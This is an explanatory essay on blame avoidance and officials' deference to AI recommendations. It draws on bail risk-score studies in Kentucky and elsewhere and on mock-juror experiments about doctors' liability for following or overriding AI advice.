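# Blame avoidance and officials' deference to AI recommendations

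## How fear of blame can lead an official to follow AI advice

Blame avoidance is behaviour meant to reduce the blame a person expects for a bad outcome, even if the decision is somewhat worse as a result. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in connection with welfare cuts and public scandals. It has since become a concern where software advises officials. Courts, welfare offices and immigration authorities have used AI systems and simpler scoring formulas that apply patterns from past cases to new ones. The worry is that officials who doubt the advice will follow it anyway, because a mistake is easier to defend if the system recommended it.

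Suppose an inspector of care homes has one team free this month and two homes to choose from. An AI system predicts a 70 per cent chance of a serious failing at home A and recommends sending the team there. The inspector knows both homes and believes the trouble is at B. If she follows the recommendation and is wrong, residents at B suffer, but she can show her superiors the recommendation. If she overrides it by sending the team to B and is wrong, residents at A suffer, and the file shows that she set aside a warning. The harm is the same either way, but following the recommendation gives her cover, meaning protection from blame.

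### Why politicians hand decisions to formulas

*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) dates the growth of blame-avoidance theory from a 1986 article by the American political scientist Kent Weaver. Weaver started from the idea that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. On this view, a government that takes a hundred dollars from each member of one group and gives it to each member of another group of the same size will lose more votes than it gains. Politicians who want to stay in office therefore often do better by avoiding blame than by seeking credit, and one way to avoid blame is to give up the power to decide.

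*Automatic Government* (Weaver, 1988) found an early case of blame avoidance in indexation, the automatic adjustment of benefits for inflation. Until 1975 Congress passed a law each time it raised Social Security benefits, so legislators could claim credit for popular increases in election years. According to the Social Security Administration's *1972 COLA Amendments*, Senator Frank Church added an immediate 20 per cent rise, and automatic yearly cost-of-living rises from 1975, to a bill on the federal debt limit. Legislators gave up their opportunity to claim credit by passing these provisions, by 78 votes to 3 in the Senate and 302 to 35 in the House. By 1988 indexed programmes made up more than a third of the federal budget. Weaver examined six policy areas, including food stamps, congressional pay and income tax brackets, and concluded that policymakers had often given up credit because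 they worried more about blame for unpopular decisions.

Formulas that take money away are a harder test of whether automatic rules protect politicians from blame. Sweden's pension reform of the 1990s lowers pensions automatically when people live longer or wages grow slowly. In *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs* (2011), Weaver called it a masterpiece of political blame avoidance. But the financial crisis of 2008 threatened a cut of about 3.3 per cent in 2010, an election year, and the five parties behind the reform softened it by changing the calculation to average the pension funds' balances over three years. In Canada, a law of the late 1990s automatically raised contributions and froze the indexation of pensions if an actuarial report found a shortfall and finance ministers could not agree on a repair. Shortly before the first report was due,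 the government dismissed the chief actuary, who said that finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions. The government denied that the dismissal was connected with his conclusions. Weaver thinks such formulas erode when the losses are large and an election is near, so they protect politicians least when politicians most want to avoid blame.

Indexation takes effect with no further decision by anyone, but a person must accept or refuse an AI recommendation and remains identified with the result.

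Hood and colleagues sort ways of avoiding blame into three strategies. Delegation, which they call an agency strategy, makes another body formally responsible. A policy strategy uses rules or procedures to remove discretion, leaving less of a choice to criticise. Presentation covers excuses, justifications and spin. Delegation and policy have to be in place before anything goes wrong, so officeholders already under attack in the press have little left except presentation. An AI system can serve all three strategies. A ministry can buy the system's scores from a contractor, instruct staff to follow them, and explain afterwards that the model recommended the decision. Wenzelburger applies the theory in this way to US criminal justice policy in *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms*.

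### The point at which an official overrides

A small model shows how much difference unequal blame can make. Suppose that exactly one of the two care homes has a serious problem and that the inspector cares only about protecting herself. Let p be her probability that the recommendation is wrong, once she has taken into account the system's track record and everything she knows about the homes. Let F be the blame she expects for following wrongly and O the blame she expects for overriding wrongly. Following costs her pF on average. Overriding costs her (1 − p)O, since an override is a mistake only if the recommendation was right. She overrides when (1 − p)O is smaller than pF, which rearranges to

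p > O / (O + F).

If the two kinds of blame are equal, the threshold is 0.5. She overrides whenever she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right, which also serves the residents best. If O is three times F, the threshold rises to 0.75. Suppose she puts p at 0.65. Her expected blame is then 0.65F if she follows the advice and 1.05F if she overrides it, so she sends the team to A while believing that A is probably the wrong home. This is defensive deference, which means following a recommendation one believes is probably wrong because overriding it would be riskier for oneself. If her probabilities are accurate, in 100 such cases the team goes to the wrong home 65 times, compared with 35 if she had overridden the advice.

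Defensive deference occurs only when the inspector puts the probability that the system is wrong between 0.5 and 0.75. Below 0.5, she has doubts but still thinks the system is more likely to be right than she is, so following it may simply be good judgment. Above 0.75, she overrides it despite the extra blame. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how good the system is, because an office that accepts 95 per cent of recommendations may have either an excellent system or frightened staff.

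O and F already include the chance that someone notices the mistake, because an undetected error does the official no harm. O can exceed F simply because overrides attract review. It can also exceed F because people often judge harm from changing something more harshly than harm from leaving it alone, or because being wrong along with others damages a reputation less than being wrong alone. A similar imbalance leads some doctors to order needless tests to guard against lawsuits.

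Few officials are purely self-protective, and the model can allow for this by adding a penalty c that the official attaches to any wrong decision, whoever gets the blame. The threshold becomes (c + O) / (2c + O + F). If F is 1 and O is 3, the threshold is 0.625 for an official who sets c at 2 and about 0.54 for one who sets it at 10. Conscientious officials therefore still defer defensively, but over a narrower range of doubt.

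In the care homes example, either mistake did the same harm, but often the harms differ. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this with a decision-maker who chooses between a safe and a risky option. Playing safe needlessly causes a loss of c₁, and taking the risk when things turn out badly causes a loss of c₂. Without blame, the best rule is to take the risk only if the probability of a bad outcome is no more than c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). The model then adds a personal penalty, Δ, for taking the risk against a "safe" recommendation and being wrong, which lowers the limit to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ). If each loss is 1 and the penalty is 2, the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The decision-maker now departs from safe advice only when at least 75 per cent sure that it is wrong, the same threshold as in the care homes example.

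Evidence that officials followed advice they thought was probably wrong does not by itself establish defensive deference, because following such advice can be the right decision. Suppose that leaving a child in danger is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary home visit. A social worker should then visit whenever the chance of danger is above one in ten. If an AI system recommends a visit that the social worker thinks is 80 per cent likely to be unnecessary, there is still a 20 per cent chance of danger, so the social worker should go whether or not they fear blame. To establish defensive deference, one also has to know why the officials followed the advice, or how much each of the two errors would have harmed the public.

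Because the penalty makes officials suppress what they privately know, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is least certain. The official can then act on her own judgment without the extra penalty for overriding a recommendation.

The imbalance reverses if an office looks down on people who rely on a machine. F then exceeds O, and the threshold falls below 0.5. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) examines this case for workers whose evaluators can see how much they rely on AI. When evaluators penalise reliance, workers of middling confidence reject recommendations that would have made them more accurate, and when evaluators reward it, workers adopt recommendations that make them less accurate. In this theory, whether officials defer too much depends on which mistake their superiors, courts and newspapers punish more.

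### How often managers decide defensively

Defensive deference is one form of defensive decision, in which someone chooses an option they think worse for the organisation or the public because it is safer for themselves. The best-known attempt to count such decisions in government is *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration. The researchers explained what a defensive decision is and asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past twelve months had a defensive component. The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17 per cent said that at least half of their ten were defensive. Managers at all six levels of the hierarchy reported such decisions.

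Managers who said their team looks for causes rather than culprits after a failure reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31). So did managers who felt able to speak up to superiors, though that link was weaker. Of the usable examples that managers volunteered, 35 per cent concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19 per cent concerned giving in to pressure from above. One manager passed over a better outsider to hire an internal candidate whom superiors favoured. Unlike doctors, most managers did not regard legal consequences as an important reason for defensive decisions. Managers whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported no more defensive decisions than the rest, although a fair number named politics as a cause.

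These are self-reports, so the figure could be too low or too high. Artinger and colleagues consider it conservative because people tend to under-report such conduct, and because managers passed the invitation down the hierarchy, so those with something to hide could decline to pass it on. But the question began with a statement that defensive decisions are frequent, which may have made respondents readier to admit to some. The category is also broad. Its examples included keeping a poor IT contractor out of inertia, which has little to do with blame. The survey makes it plausible that officials sometimes put their own safety first, but it included no questions about AI, so it cannot give a rate for defensive deference.

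A correlation between defensive decisions and teams that blame people for mistakes also doesn't show which causes the other. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Coping with uncertainty*, an experiment in which 315 managers in a large organisation responded to written scenarios. Managers made more defensive choices when people in the team did not feel safe admitting mistakes and the leader did not seem authentic. Either a safe team or an authentic leader was enough to offset the lack of the other. Battini and Decarolis used Italian records to study behaviour outside questionnaires in *Defensive Administration*. They treated the market in liability insurance for public officers as evidence that defensive behaviour exists, and estimated its effects by comparing the activity of the Court of Auditors, which polices public spending, with the timing of calls for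 tender on public works.

### Other reasons to follow the advice

An official who accepts a bad recommendation may not have thought about blame. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists several explanations together: officials lack the time, context or skills to judge the case themselves, they want to minimise their own responsibility, or they tend to believe computers. People often use "automation bias" for all of these, but here it means only relying too much on a machine's output through misplaced trust or inattention, without any thought of blame. An inspector with automation bias sincerely believes the trouble is at home A, or doesn't consider whether it is.

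Workload can also lead an official to follow AI advice, even one who is neither gullible nor afraid. In the model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person can accept the AI's answer or make the effort to work the case out independently. A rational person accepts the answer when the likely gain in accuracy is smaller than the effort. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions, which would help a tired caseworker but might do little for a scared one. The remaining explanation is justified trust, where the official knows the system is usually right and defers to it as a careful person would.

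Researchers can distinguish these explanations, though seldom from acceptance rates. Defensive deference should decrease when overriding becomes safer for the official, for example when nobody reviews overrides or when reviewers examine wrongly followed and wrongly overridden advice equally. Automation bias should not change under those conditions, but it should decrease with training and evidence of the system's errors. If workload is the cause, more time per case should reduce deference. The clearest evidence would be a record of what the official believed before deciding, because only the defensive official follows advice while privately thinking it the worse choice.

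Deference is not necessarily the norm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice, as well as several studies that found frequent overrides. A theory that officials follow AI advice because they fear blame also has to explain these overrides.

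### Four claims to keep apart

The suggestion that AI advice gives officials cover bundles together four claims, each of which could be true without the others.

The mildest claim is that officials expect less blame if they follow AI advice. Interviews or surveys can test this because it concerns officials' beliefs. It is not obviously true. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that going against the prevailing norm increased regret, as the theory would predict, but also that relying on AI evoked more regret than relying on a human adviser. An official may therefore feel safer following a consultant's report than a model's output.

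Officials who expect blame may not change their decisions to avoid it. They may accept the blame because they care about the outcome or take professional pride in their judgment. To test whether expecting blame changes decisions, researchers need to observe what officials decide when the blame varies and the information stays the same.

Officials may be mistaken in believing that superiors, courts and the public go easier on someone who followed an AI recommendation. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments on crises in which elected executives who accepted blame kept more public support than those who deflected it. Deference does the same damage even if it does not protect the official.

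Finally, all of this may not hold for ministers, even if it holds for junior officials. A caseworker answers to a supervisor who may have ordered the use of the AI system, while a minister answers to parliament and may have bought the system. Hood and colleagues give reason for this doubt in their account of two school exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. Separate public bodies ran or supervised the exams, and the head of the Scottish body and the chair of the English regulator both left their posts. Yet ministers admitted both the problem and their own responsibility within two to three weeks of the first hostile coverage, and the English education secretary, Estelle Morris, also resigned in October 2002.

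## Bail judges and risk scores in Kentucky

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home to await trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail.

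If White would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, bail at that level was a mistake, but nobody can prove it, because he was in jail the whole time. When a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everybody can see the mistake. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that several feared news stories about such releases. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, of not wanting to read about today's decision in tomorrow's edition. Judges in two of the four counties stood for re-election. Esthappan found no similar public scrutiny of judges who jailed low-risk people. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to make a defensive decision, even without a risk score, and set bail for people she thinks are safe to release.

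### Adding a recommendation to an existing score

Many American courts help judges decide bail by giving them a risk score, which estimates how likely an outcome is. Courts often introduce the score together with a recommendation about what to do, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changes decisions, but Kentucky introduced them separately.

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used the same checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or face another arrest. The checklist was far simpler than modern AI. A court employee, known as a pretrial officer, interviewed the defendant, answered twelve yes-or-no questions and added up the points. For example, a pending case added seven points and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then described the case to a judge over the phone and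 could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

In June 2011 the state legislature, which wanted fewer people in jail, passed a law recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent of cases. The new recommendation covered scores below 14, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have kept bail as it was.

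### Two explanations with different predictions

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright used this change to test two explanations of how recommendations work. The first is that they matter only because they contain information about risk. If so, bail decisions should have stayed the same, because Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels on which the advice was based. The second is that a visible mistake does less harm to a judge who followed a recommendation, because part of the blame goes to whoever wrote it. In that case, judges should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail and treated high-risk defendants as before.

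Her model resembles the one for the care-home inspector, except that the judge mostly has to worry about one kind of mistake. Let m be the probability that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and M the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let d be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the cost to the judge of jailing someone. If a defendant posts bail and then reoffends, the model assumes that the judge escapes criticism, because the harsher choice looks justified. Release then costs the judge mM on average and money bail costs dD, so the judge sets money bail when

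m > dD / M.

Suppose D is 1, M is 10 and d is 0.5. The judge sets money bail for every defendant whose risk is above 5 per cent. If a recommendation to release cuts M to 5, the limit rises to 10 per cent. A defendant with a 7 per cent risk now goes home, although the judge's opinion of that defendant has not changed.

### What changed after June 2011

Albright studied the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases. She left out offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because otherwise the mix of defendants would have changed along with the advice.

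Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, or about half, from a starting rate of 31 per cent in the cases with a recommendation. High-risk cases showed no similar rise. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. One weakness is that the period before the law covers less than three months, because Kentucky had revised the checklist in March 2011. Albright found no sign that release rates in the two groups were already diverging, but such a short period gave her little chance to detect it.

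Her second comparison was between defendants just below and just above the cut-off between scores of 13 and 14. They are much alike, but only those with 13 or less received the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of that gap had other causes, since those defendants were also labelled "moderate" rather than "high" risk and less often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, or about 40 per cent of the 16 per cent release rate among defendants who scored 14.

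The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing the level for the first time. To estimate this effect, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react to the label the same way whenever they hear it, they must already have been using it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). She therefore calculated that new attention to the labels could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

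The 30 to 40 per cent figure applies only to defendants near the cut-off, so it is not a correction of the 50 per cent figure, which covers all low- and moderate-risk cases. The range also understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treats each estimate as exact and those from before the law are based on few cases.

Albright's last check, which avoids most of this arithmetic, was limited to people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about 7 per cent of cases. Judges have little need of a checklist to see that such people are low-risk, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66 per cent.

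This is good evidence that a recommendation can change a judge's decisions without adding any new information about the defendant. Albright cites two other studies that point the same way. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used arithmetic mistakes in American sentencing guidelines to show that recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low affected judges' sentences. Hausman (2024) studied US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which decides whether to detain people it wants to deport. The agency's release rate fell by 50 per cent after it removed release recommendations from its risk assessments. But it changed its predictions at the same time, so Hausman's result cannot show how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

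### Whether blame explains the change

Albright inferred the role of blame from the judges' behaviour rather than measuring it, after ruling out that they had learned something new about risk. But advice can also influence people in ways that involve neither new information nor blame.

The judges may have been obeying the law. Albright calls the new rule a recommendation, and judges could easily depart from it, but its wording is stronger. Under Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant without money bail and "shall release" a moderate-risk one. Judges could still refuse, because the section let the court decide how much risk a defendant posed. The 2011 text did not mention the checklist, although a later version tells courts to consider it. A judge might have released more people simply because the legislature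 had decided that Kentucky jailed too many, without considering her own reputation. Her decisions would look the same as those Albright observed, including the rise in releases among people who were obviously low-risk.

If blame did affect judges' decisions, the legislature's backing protected them more than the checklist did. Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature that established the recommendation. Her paper also mentions judges in New York City who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A judge who can cite a statute is probably better protected from blame than an official who can cite only a contractor's software, so the Kentucky result may overstate how much an AI system alone would protect officials.

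Judges may also follow a recommendation to save time if they must write down their reasons for departing from it. In Kentucky, according to Albright, a judge only had to give the officer a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". The 2011 legislation required a written order in two narrower situations. One was refusing to release a defendant who had earned enough credit towards bail, at $100 for each day in jail. The other, under Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* (2011), was refusing release in drug cases where a conviction would normally lead to probation. Paperwork is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though it could have contributed in drug cases.

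The effect also seems to have faded. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the same reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported that she found the rate of release without having to post bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they cannot show how long the effect lasted.

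Blame avoidance does not easily explain this decline. The instruction to release low-risk defendants stayed in the statute, so any protection it gave judges in 2011 should have continued. Judges may have learned that it protected them less than they had hoped, or they may have been responding to attention to the new law that later faded. Esthappan reads Stevenson's results in the second way, as a sign that administrative support for the scores had waned. Kentucky also replaced the checklist with a different tool in July 2013. Comparing judges who faced an election soon with judges who did not would test more directly whether blame was involved.

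Kentucky's recommendation favoured release, the choice that exposes a judge to criticism, so Albright's result is not an example of defensive deference even if she is right about blame. Before 2011 some judges may have set bail defensively for people they thought were safe to release, and the law may have let them act on that belief. Protection from blame would then have improved their decisions. No record exists of what the judges believed, so nobody can tell whether some released people against their own judgment. If blame is the explanation, the study does support the claim that expected blame changes decisions.

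Even after the change, judges set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it, according to Albright's figures.

### What judges say about their scores

*Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (Hartmann and Wenzelburger, 2021) reports six interviews with people such as judges, lawyers and administrators in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, where courts and prosecutors use COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment with 137 questions. The researchers expected officials to value the chance to shift blame onto the software, but nobody mentioned it, and interviewees talked about certainty instead. One compared judging without such tools to throwing darts, and said the tools brought "a level of certainty" that had not existed before. Another said that prosecutors had become willing to offer better deals to first-time marijuana dealers with low scores.

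Hartmann and Wenzelburger conclude that reducing uncertainty matters much more to these officials than avoiding blame. If so, some of the officials' reliance on the score may be closer to automation bias than to fear of blame. The score is a probability based on other people's cases, so an official who treats it as a certainty is trusting it too much.

But these interviews are weak evidence that blame is unimportant. There were only six, in a county that had volunteered to pioneer the method, and most of the interviewees had helped decide whether and how to adopt the tools. The researchers considered blame too sensitive to ask about directly, and they acknowledge that people may have preferred not to bring it up. Some answers were also ambiguous. One interviewee liked being able to say, with a clear conscience, that they had used the information available, which might express relief at having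 done their best or a defence prepared in advance.

One judge in Esthappan's study admitted to sometimes citing the risk score to justify a decision a victim did not want. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges usually began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they disliked a score, they introduced their own view of the case with "despite" the score. One judge said she would dismiss a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. The same judge jailed a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

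These judges valued the protection from blame that risk scores offered, and they used it selectively. A judge who decides first and then cites the score if it agrees is protecting herself, but the score has not changed her decision. The interviews are therefore better evidence that judges expect protection than that they defer to the scores to get it. Esthappan did not compare the judges' accounts with outcomes across their cases. Interviews with judges also cannot establish whether the public is more forgiving of a judge who followed a score, which researchers have tested in survey experiments.

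Esthappan adds that the political risk of an override depends on its direction. Judges risk criticism if they release someone against a score and that person offends again, but they face no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggests. Albright gives an example of such criticism from Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man who had received low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. The difference in political risk may help explain why Kentucky's judges rejected so many recommendations to release. A recommendation to detain would probably be harder to reject, because the judge would be showing leniency against official advice.

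### When overriding makes decisions worse

Whether a judge does harm by deferring to an algorithm despite doubts depends on how good the doubts are. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them, which they often did.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. For each judge, they could then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as the judge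 did. They kept the share fixed because otherwise a judge would look worse simply for releasing more people.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to the rest in experience and political affiliation, but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey about when they set money bail, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

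Some of the bad overrides may have been attempts to avoid blame. The weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Angelova and colleagues regard this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright notes that the pattern would also fit a fear of public scrutiny, which makes leniency riskier for judges just after such a crime.

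Most of these judges could have reduced misconduct without jailing more people by following the algorithm more often. In the care-home example, deference did harm because the inspector's doubts were accurate. If an official's doubts are no better than chance, fear of overriding the algorithm may improve her decisions. But the same fear would discourage the tenth of judges who did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a court could not identify these judges in advance by their experience or politics.

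## Doctors, malpractice and AI diagnosis

A doctor who misses a tumour may face a malpractice lawsuit, whereas a judge who releases the wrong defendant may face a hostile news story. To win the lawsuit, the patient has to show that the doctor gave inadequate care and that this caused the injury. Care is inadequate if it falls below the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably competent doctor would give in the same circumstances. A bad result is not enough for the patient to win, because competent doctors also make mistakes.

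This makes medicine a good place to measure blame. Researchers can ask mock jurors the question a real jury would answer, and vary only what the AI advised and whether the doctor followed it. They can also draw on decades of research into whether fear of lawsuits changes what doctors do.

### How fear of lawsuits changes treatment

Defensive medicine is care that departs from sound medical practice mainly because the doctor worries about legal liability. It usually means doing too much, such as ordering a scan the doctor considers pointless, but it can also mean turning away patients with complicated problems.

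Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties such as emergency medicine, neurosurgery and obstetrics. As Chan reports in *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common*, 93 per cent said they practised defensive medicine, and 43 per cent said they had used clinically unnecessary scans. Among emergency doctors, 70 per cent said they often ordered more tests than the patient needed. The survey took place during a state malpractice crisis, and doctors who wanted the law changed had a reason to report waste. Doctors with past malpractice claims reported no more defensive medicine than other doctors.

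American military hospitals offer a better test, because active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent treatment there. Their family members can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups using the closure of hospitals on military bases, which changed where patients went for reasons unrelated to their health. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5 per cent with no measurable harm to patients, although Frakes and Gruber call this evidence only suggestive. An earlier study, *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, found that legal reforms easing the pressure on doctors cut spending on elderly heart patients by 5 to 9 per cent, without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

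Fear of blame seems to change treatment, but by much less than the 93 per cent might suggest. Most doctors may practise some defensive medicine even if it is only a small part of what they do. Fear also doesn't always lead to more treatment. MIT News describes a later finding that the risk of a lawsuit makes doctors intervene slightly less in childbirth.

Defensive medicine may also protect doctors from malpractice claims. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* describes a study of more than 18 million hospital admissions in Florida. Among doctors in internal medicine, the fifth who spent least per patient had a 1.5 per cent chance of an alleged malpractice incident in the following year, compared with 0.3 per cent for the fifth who spent most. The study could not establish why. The extra spending may have prevented errors, or it may have persuaded patients and lawyers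 that the doctor had been thorough.

Habits that doctors adopt to protect themselves can become part of the standard of care. Studdert and colleagues warned that the more often doctors order tests of little value, the more likely such tests are to become the legal standard. The same could happen with AI. If most doctors follow its advice because that feels safer, following it becomes normal practice, and a doctor who overrides it becomes harder to defend.

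### Unusual advice and the standard of care

Some legal scholars expected fear of lawsuits to make doctors override AI too often. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that the law favours doctors who give standard care. A doctor who followed AI advice to do something unusual, and harmed the patient, would lose that protection. Doctors would therefore accept AI advice only when it matched standard practice, even if the unusual treatment was better for the patient.

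In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the prediction on about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a case that Price and colleagues had devised. A hospital's AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

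The researchers set out four models of how jurors might judge:

- **Follow the AI:** the doctor is safer for accepting the advice, whatever it is.
- **Follow standard care:** the doctor is safer for giving the standard dose, whatever the AI recommended. This is the model behind Price and colleagues' prediction.
- **Follow both:** jurors give the doctor credit for each.
- **Discretion:** neither makes much difference, because jurors leave the choice to the doctor.

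The results fitted the third model best. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.77 on average, and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted it still scored slightly better than those who rejected it (5.09 against 4.55), although the second model predicts that rejecting it is safer.

The large gap for standard advice overstates the AI's influence, because a doctor who rejects the standard dose also departs from standard care. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose avoids this problem. Those who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the unusual dose (5.09 and 3.87). Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one added only 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended.

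In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

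| Who judged | Accepts standard dose | Rejects standard dose | Accepts unusual dose | Rejects unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

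All three new groups judged it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it, but they rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally reasonable. The researchers counted two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points. That threshold is loose, since the gaps for standard advice, between 0.51 and 0.72 points, are no larger. Still, the results don't support the prediction that doctors would be safer rejecting unusual advice.

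The AI's recommendation mattered less to Americans in 2023 than it had in 2020. Among doctors who gave the same dose, participants rated those whose choice matched the AI's recommendation 0.42 points more favorably, about a third of the 2020 difference. Tobia and colleagues had expected the legal incentive to follow AI to grow as its use became more common. The decline may reflect a change in attitudes or in who took part. Nearly half of the American participants in the second study dropped out or failed the attention checks, while about a third failed the checks in the first.

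The care-home inspector's formula, O / (O + F), can turn these ratings into a rough estimate of how sure a doctor would have to be before overriding the AI. If each point below 7 counts as one unit of blame, the 2020 ratings for standard advice give 1.23 for following wrongly (F) and 3.13 for overriding wrongly (O), so the threshold is 72 per cent. With the American ratings from 2023, it is 59 per cent. For unusual advice the thresholds are 56 and 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that equal blame would give. A rating scale is a crude measure of blame, but the calculation suggests that fear of lawsuits favours following AI advice mainly when the advice is conventional.

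Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so the two experiments cannot show whether following the AI protects a doctor or whether overriding it merely adds risk.

### When a radiologist overrules the AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues included that comparison in an experiment published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 members of the public judged lawsuits against a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Some participants read a version with no AI. In the others, an AI system had either detected the problem or missed it too, and some participants also learned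 how often the system made mistakes.

In each version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. When there was no AI, 56.3 per cent of participants found the radiologist liable. The figure was 72.9 per cent when the AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50.0 per cent when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that jurors would judge radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with an AI system that had found an abnormality.

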